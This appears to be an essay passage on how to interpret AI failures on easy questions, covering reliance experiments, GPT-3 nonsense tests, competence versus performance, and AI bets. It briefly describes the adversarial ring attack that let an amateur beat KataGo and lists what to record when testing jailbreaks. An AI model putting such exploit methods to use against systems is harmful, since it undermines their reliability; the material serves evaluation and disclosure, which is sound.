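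The type of question matters as well. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people judge AI by what is hard for humans, so they take a failure on an easy task as strong evidence that it performs poorly overall. In their lab experiments, this distorted people's expectations and could lead them to choose poorly when deciding whether to use AI. This tendency would also explain why a miscounted letter attracts more attention than a mistake in a tax calculation.

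A later experiment found less of this in people's behavior. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more.

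Unlike readers of a screenshot, participants in this experiment saw every attempt and a summary of the error rate. This may be why the kind of error made so little difference. Participants also responded only weakly to the error rate. If the tool had kept succeeding as often as it did in the demonstration, a try would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only six cents, while the value of a try fell by 20. Some of that caution makes sense, because participants had to write their own prompts and might have expected to do worse.

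How well a question's difficulty for people predicts a model's mistakes has changed over time. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical text tasks. The models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder, but on most tasks they made some mistakes even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on the harder questions. A user who had seen a model correctly add two very large numbers therefore couldn't safely assume that it would correctly add 3,913 and 92.

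Zhou and colleagues also had people check the models' answers, and the checkers often accepted wrong ones. This was more of a problem with newer models, which gave plausible wrong answers to questions that older models had failed to answer at all. A user who reports 20 attempts without a failure may therefore have missed some, in which case the 14% limit is too optimistic.

In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues describe "dozens of anecdotal examples" of similar problems in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problems persisted after GPT-4, but not whether they had become rarer.

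By late 2026, how hard people found a question had become a poor guide to whether models would get it right, at least on questions chosen to make models fail. Across 19 kinds of question, Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do worse on the kinds people did better on (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects in pictures, where the models often failed. Someone who concludes that a model can't reason because it miscounted the mugs in a photograph would usually be wrong.

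### What to record

A report of a failure is far more useful if other people can repeat it and work out a rate from it. Nguyen and colleagues list what researchers should keep when they test jailbreaks, and a shorter version would suit ordinary users:

- the exact prompt and everything before it in the conversation, including any saved instructions
- the model's name, the app and plan, the reasoning level, whether it could search the web, and the date
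- how many other prompts the user tried first, and what happened with each
- the results of sending the same prompt in at least ten new conversations
- the results of a few near copies or, for a jailbreak, of the plain request sent just as often
- what the user counted as a failure, decided before the repeats, and whether anyone else agreed

The repeats matter because a single result can be very misleading. One model in Opper's test got the car wash question right once and then wrong ten times in a row. The answer that prompted the report shouldn't count as one of the ten. The user repeats the question only because that answer was wrong, so including it would make the failure rate look too high.

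Suppose a user tries 15 trick questions, and the model gets one wrong. The user then asks that question in ten new conversations, and the model gets it wrong four times. The failure rate for this question is about 40%, although with only ten tries it could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The rate across the user's trick questions is one in 15, or about 7%. The rate for ordinary questions is probably lower still, because the user was trying to write questions the model would get wrong. If the user had posted only the original wrong answer, readers would have had to guess all three rates.

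A full record of a jailbreak includes a prompt that works, so it should go to the developer instead of onto social media. A public post can still give the model, the date and the number of attempts.

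## Whether a failure shows that an ability is missing

A model may get a question wrong nine times out of ten and still have the ability the user wanted to test. People also give wrong answers to questions they could work out, because they misread them or answer too quickly. Concluding from a failure that an ability is missing takes a further argument, which is weaker than it looks.

### The argument from failure

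When people see a chatbot fail an easy question and conclude that it can't reason, they are relying on something like this:

1. The model failed this task.
2. The task needs ability A.
3. A system with A would not have failed here.

So the model lacks A.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Premise 2 means only that a system without A can't do the task. Success is therefore evidence of A, but the premise gives no reason to count failure as evidence that A is missing. Swimming across a river requires the ability to swim, but a good swimmer may still fail to get across in a strong current.

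Sometimes premise 1 is false, because the model didn't really fail. In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, some unfinished sentences. In one, the speaker grew up in Trenton, and the text stopped just before naming the language they spoke fluently. GPT-2 added "Spanish", which Marcus counted as an error. The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed in *My Bet* (2022). Americans who grew up speaking English rarely tell each other that they are fluent in it, so a text that mentions fluency is probably about another language. A newer version of GPT-3 also wrote "Spanish", but when Alexander asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, it answered "English".

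Premise 2 usually names one ability when the task requires several. Counting the r's in "strawberry" requires both spelling the word and counting letters. If a user types the letters with spaces between them, the model only has to count. If it then gets the right answer, it could already count when it failed the original question.

Premise 3 is almost never strictly true, since people and machines sometimes fail at things they can do. In Opper's car wash poll, 28.5% of people chose to walk, and few of them can have been unable to see that a car wash needs a car. A more defensible premise is that a system with A would *probably* not have failed. How strongly a failure suggests that A is missing then depends on how often systems with A fail anyway.

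Suppose that models without an ability fail a question 90% of the time and models with it fail 20% of the time. A failure is then 4.5 times as likely if the ability is missing, and someone who was 50% sure that it was missing should now be about 82% sure. But if the question is tricky enough that models with the ability fail it 60% of the time, the same person should be only 60% sure. People write trick questions to catch those who could have answered correctly, so a wrong answer to one is fairly weak evidence that the ability is missing.

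### GPT-3 and nonsense questions

An early dispute over GPT-3 was about premise 3. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the programmer Kevin Lacker asked the model how many eyes the sun has, and it answered one. He also asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and it answered two. When he asked whether it understood these questions, it answered yes.

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, as OpenAI had not yet trained it to be a helpful chatbot. Lacker had put each question after five sensible questions with straight answers, a format that OpenAI recommended, so the most likely continuation was another straight answer. His experiment showed that GPT-3 wouldn't object to nonsense in this setup, which mattered to anyone planning to build a product on it. It was poor evidence that the model couldn't recognise nonsense, because a model that could might well have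 continued the text in the same way. Lacker noted that other prompts could change the results drastically.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, then wrote an introduction that described an AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and included two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a longer test of this idea, with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. For example, it rejected a question about how many eyes a foot has and correctly answered that a chicken has two.

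GPT-3 rejected 93% of the nonsense questions and 19% of the sensible ones, which gives a score of 0.74 on the selectivity measure used for the car wash question. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart would score about zero. So Lacker's result was mostly due to the setup, and GPT-3 did have some ability to recognise nonsense.

The same test also showed that this ability was fragile. At first GPT-3 labeled a question about how a hard drive works as nonsense, apparently because both of the prompt's examples that began with "how" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "how" questions to the prompt fixed this. When the tester rewrote the prompt's nonsense examples as sensible questions, GPT-3 still labeled six of the eight new versions as nonsense, including one about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. These eight aren't in the 36, so the overall score overstates how well the model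 did.

In July 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern drew a general lesson from such cases: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern reported that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, some other prompt or setting nearly always worked. The second half of Gwern's claim is logically right, because a failure shows only what happens with one prompt, and nobody can try them all. But the first half is too strong, because a few successes don't prove knowledge either. A model that replied "yo be real" to every question would have caught all the nonsense ones without being able to recognize nonsense.

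Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than meaningful questions from nonsense. Davis used a similar prompt that allowed the answer "I don't know" and asked meaningful but odd questions. GPT-3 classified three of them as nonsense, including whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

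But some of GPT-3's answers were discriminating. When Davis asked for the name of the prophet Amos's mother, it said it didn't know, and when he asked for the name of his pet lobster, it replied "yo be real". Davis concluded that the model did better than chance but was not reliable, which fairly sums up the dispute. GPT-3 could detect nonsense to some degree, but it too often confused nonsense with questions that were merely strange.

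### Competence and performance

Psychologists commonly distinguish competence from performance to describe a system that fails at something it can do. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Firestone (2020) explains the distinction, which comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

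Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know about gravity or that they have poor control of their hands. To find out which, psychologists designed a test that doesn't involve hands. They showed babies objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the babies stared longer at the floating ones. Firestone takes this to mean that the babies knew about gravity all along.

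The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but they also lack the right vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because he still failed when he didn't have to speak, it became more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

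Firestone wrote mainly about programs that classify images. In one example, a program confidently applies the label "crossword puzzle" to patterns that look like visual static to people. The program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from the same list agreed with it more often than they would have by chance. Language models are also constrained, because they receive tokens instead of letters, and researchers sometimes make them answer in one word or, as with the altered riddles, without reasoning first.

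Comparisons with people can also be unfair because critics score the machine against an inflated picture of human competence, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". People who say that no human would make a certain mistake often haven't checked. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander did check, by asking a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT-3. She got 73% right, compared with 63% for the model. If these were the fifteen questions from *My Bet*, the gap is only one or two answers, and one child is too few to set a baseline. Still, nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she had no understanding of the world.

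Alexander also cites interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria held with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears are there. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander takes this as a sign that people have to learn abstract reasoning. But the man may have been able to draw the conclusion and refused to assert it on a stranger's word. He added that he would believe an old man who had been there and seen a white bear. If he was following a different rule about when to answer, his failure showed nothing about his logic, just as GPT-3's answer about the sun showed little about whether it could recognise nonsense.

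### What it means for a model to have an ability

The distinction is useful only if we can tell a hidden ability from a missing one, which requires a definition of ability. An old definition in philosophy is that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. Philosophers have adapted this to language models, but because it isn't clear that a model ever tries to do anything, they replace trying with a condition about what best explains the model's output. On this account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions (a wording, a set of examples, a sampling method), it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

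One way to test whether a model is adding is to change the question. If a model that answers "57" to 23 + 34 is adding, its answer should change to 58 when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. Suppose the user first tells the model to answer 57 to every question, and it does. Its answer to 23 + 34 is still right, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. It isn't adding, so its right answer is no evidence that it can.

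GPT-3's judgments about which questions are nonsense pass half of this test. They changed when a question about a foot became one about a chicken, as they should have, but they also changed with details that should not have mattered, such as whether a question mentioned Hawaii and rainbows. GPT-3 was partly comparing each question with the examples in its prompt.

Some models answered Malek and colleagues' trivial puzzles with steps from the famous hard versions. The best explanation is that they were reproducing a known solution. If so, these failures are weak evidence that the models can't solve the easy puzzles.

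Excusing failures in this way would make every model seem able to do everything if evaluators could discard any wrong answer by declaring that the model wasn't attempting the task. The account therefore requires evaluators to choose the test for discarding answers in advance, and it counts the result as weaker evidence the more answers they discard. If a model attempts only five questions out of a hundred, getting all five right is very little evidence that it has the ability.

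The account also helps explain why the two sides of the GPT-3 dispute were addressing different questions. In its general form, an evaluator looks for any conditions under which the model succeeds, which is close to Gwern's question. But an evaluator can instead test the model only under the conditions that users will have. Someone with a free chatbot can change the wording of a question but not the sampling method or the developer's hidden instructions. GPT-3 could recognise nonsense when given a good prompt, but a user who knew only the default prompt couldn't get it to do so.

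### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than the best human professionals. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against it without a computer's help during play. He used a method that researchers had discovered by training a second program, over more than a million games, to look for weaknesses in KataGo. The attacker slowly builds a ring around a group of KataGo's stones while making distracting moves elsewhere. An ordinary club player would see the danger, but KataGo doesn't react until it is too late.

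According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited such attacks on the Go program KataGo as one reason to think current methods won't lead to general intelligence. The case is a good test of whether a failure shows that an ability is missing, because nobody can blame the wording of a prompt. KataGo plays on an ordinary board and had all the training it needed to play to win.

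KataGo repeatedly lost to a trick involving groups of stones that form a ring, in positions where it had every chance to respond. This is excellent evidence that it lacked the ability to judge such groups. It doesn't show that KataGo can't play Go well, since it beats everyone who doesn't know the trick, or that it can't judge whether a group is safe, since it can do so in nearly all positions. When people draw the wrong conclusion from such cases, it is often because they describe the missing ability too broadly.

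A narrow gap can still be serious. KataGo's weakness wasn't apparent from its overall strength, and later attempts to remove the weakness by training didn't make such programs secure, because researchers found new attacks that worked on the retrained versions. The gap makes little difference to someone who wants a practice opponent, but it would matter a great deal if money depended on the result and opponents could look up how to exploit it.

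### When every failure has an excuse

Marcus and Davis had already considered the reply that a different prompt would have worked. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they describe someone who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it but can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." They then found that GPT-3 answered correctly, choosing "safe", when the prompt introduced the story as one of several questions about mixtures that might be dangerous and offered two answers, dangerous or safe.

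They object that nobody can know in advance which wordings will produce the right answer. This objection is decisive for anyone who needs to rely on a model, because a user who keeps rewording a question until the answer is right must already know the right answer.

One right answer after several rewordings is weak evidence that the model had the ability all along. On a question with two possible answers, a model that guesses at random is right half the time, so someone who tries five wordings has a 97% chance of getting at least one right answer. If any success counts as proof of the ability and every failure is blamed on the wording, no result could count against the claim. Anyone who makes such a claim should say beforehand how wide a range of wordings the model can handle, then test it on wordings they haven't seen.

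The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, argues that a person who searches for a good prompt contributes knowledge of their own. An experiment that uses that prompt therefore measures what the person and the model can do together. When a larger model does better with the same prompt, it may have become better only at guessing what the person wants, not at the task itself.

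In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies reasoning in AI, questions whether a success shows that an ability is present. A model may get a question right by retrieving something similar from its training data, or by using a shortcut. One program that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs was relying partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. It would have failed on photographs without this pattern. When a system stops succeeding after a small change like this, it may have had a different ability from the one people credited it with.

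That is why researchers test matched pairs of questions, as with the couch and the lamp in CORE-100. But the sceptics' position can become untestable too. If they take every failure as proof that a model doesn't understand, and every success as a shortcut or a retrieved answer, no result could show that it does. A sceptic who suspects a shortcut should name it and predict which new questions will make it fail. Davis did this with GPT-3, correctly predicting that it would reject unusual but meaningful questions.

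### What would count as absence

Gwern's slogan doesn't mean that the absence of an ability is beyond evidence. Nobody can prove that a lake contains no pike by fishing, but after enough days with the right bait, most people would stop expecting one. A missing ability becomes a good explanation when a model:

- fails across many natural wordings and settings that the tester chose in advance
- fails with help, such as worked examples, more time to reason, or any facts it might not know
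- succeeds at similar tasks that need everything except the ability in question
- fails on new questions even after training on many similar ones

In Jo's trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash question, the model kept failing but nearly always corrected itself after one pointed follow-up question, so it had the common sense it needed but did not habitually use it unprompted. However, success after a hint is weak evidence of ability if the hint nearly gives away the answer, because almost any model would then succeed. A general instruction to think carefully is a fairer test.

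Training a model on a task is the strongest kind of help. nost compares it to putting food at the end of a maze. A mouse that wants the food will use any ability it has to get there, whereas an early language model like GPT-3 was not trained to perform tasks as well as it could. It was trained to predict what all sorts of people would write, including ignorant people, so predicting well partly meant reproducing their mistakes. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with a prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained on each task. nost thought that either prompting had hidden much of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had achieved very little.

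This excuse is weaker for today's chatbots, because developers now train them to give correct and helpful answers. When one gets an easy question wrong, it is unlikely to be imitating an ignorant writer. Premise 3 is still not strictly true of them, but a failure is stronger evidence of a missing ability than it was in 2020.

Success after training is harder to interpret, because the training may have created the ability. Firestone describes image programs that labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. After training on pictures in which texture was useless as a clue, programs of the same kind relied on shape and labelled it a cat. Firestone concludes that the original programs could always have done this but had never needed to. The experiment shows that such programs can learn to use shape, but not that the original ones already could. nost thinks the distinction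 rarely matters in practice, since adjusting a tiny part of a language model often works about as well as retraining all of it, which suggests that the model could already recognise most of what it needed.

Failure after training is much easier to interpret. Firestone cites a study in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on simple drawings of shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one was inside the other. But all nine stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The networks had the same two answers to choose from as people did, and blurred vision couldn't explain the result. Those nine networks therefore seem to have lacked the ability, though this doesn't show that every later network would.

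### What became of earlier failures

Critics have often presented a failure as a sign that a whole approach to AI had reached its limit. In January 2020 Marcus listed simple prompts that GPT-2 got wrong and called the failures a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. In *My Bet*, Alexander tried nine of those prompts, and six others that GPT-3 had failed, on the newest version of GPT-3. A year later, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* tested GPT-4 on all fifteen.

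| Prompts | Newer GPT-3 (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that GPT-2 failed | 5 to 7 right | 9 right |
| Six that GPT-3 failed | 4.5 right | 6 right |

(The half mark is for a story about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court. The newer GPT-3 still let him wear it but noted that this wasn't normal.)

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus conceded that models had improved on many of the examples, but objected that Alexander had retested only the failures. This is a serious flaw, because GPT-3's answers vary from one run to the next. Marcus and Davis's full list had 157 prompts, of which GPT-3 got 71 right, or 45%. If every prompt had the same 45% chance of success, rerunning six failures on the *unchanged* model would produce two or three right answers. Retesting only failures also misses questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Davis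 reran the whole list and found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had, and that the new model did worse on some prompts.

Others suspected that OpenAI had fixed the published examples by hand. The company did employ about 40 contractors to label training data, as *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) points out, but this doesn't show that they corrected these answers. Alexander tried a similar new example alongside each of Marcus's and found no sign of hand-fixing. A reader who rephrased a couple of the prompts found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another reader noted that the articles about these failures mostly quoted the wrong answers, so a model wouldn't obviously learn the right ones from reading those articles.

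GPT-4's score of fifteen out of fifteen is too high to be due to chance, but the questions were the ones most likely to be in its training data. Whole categories of question provide better evidence. One reader argued that if some kind of problem were permanently hard for language models, somebody should be able to build a test of it that models keep failing. SimpleBench came close to being such a test, but the best models have since matched people's scores on it.

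Alexander also made a bet that nobody could settle by patching a few answers. In 2022, image generators could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, they put it on the astronaut. A commenter, Vitor, thought fixing this would take a real internal model of the world. Alexander bet him $100 that by June 2025 the best image generator would get at least three of five such scenes completely right, with ten tries at each.

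*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports best scores of zero out of five at the time of the bet, one in September 2022, two in January 2024, and five in June 2025, all on the first try. Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed that Alexander had won. But Alexander had expected such problems to disappear within a few months, and had announced victory after three months, when independent graders gave the images only one out of five. The winning model also still failed on a more complicated scene with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven holding a key.

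Marcus had predicted something like this for language models, writing that it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4 where one had been enough before. He offered to bet that he and Davis could still find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected the same. Both were right, and SaliTrap shows that in 2026 researchers can still build question sets on which leading models do badly. But some failures could remain at almost any level of ability. Predictions that a particular failure will last have a poor record, at least among those that people wrote down and checked.

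The record doesn't show whether larger models alone would have been enough to overcome these failures. In 2021, nost predicted that bigger language models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of enlarging them. Developers have since made models larger, but they have also trained them to reason before answering and connected them to other software. So nost and Marcus may have been right that the methods of 2020 had limits, and the failures they took as signs of those limits may have gone away because the methods changed.

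In 2026 AI models solved open problems in mathematics, which is a clear case of abstract reasoning. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, produced the initial proofs of two new theorems without human guidance, and mathematicians used them as starting points for the final versions. In the same year, the standard GPT-5.4 respected fewer than half of the presence conditions in CORE-100, the kind of condition in the car wash question. The Pro version uses more computing time on each answer, which probably accounts for some of the difference. But the newest models still miss some easy questions, as Kelly and colleagues found with GPT-6.2 Astra.

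In 2020, someone could have used premise 3, with "reasoning" as the ability, to conclude that a system with such gaps couldn't do original mathematics. That conclusion would have been wrong. The reverse inference also fails, because proving a hard theorem doesn't guarantee that the same model will notice that a shop is closed. People expect these abilities to go together because they usually do in people, but a model that is good at mathematics has to be tested separately on errands.
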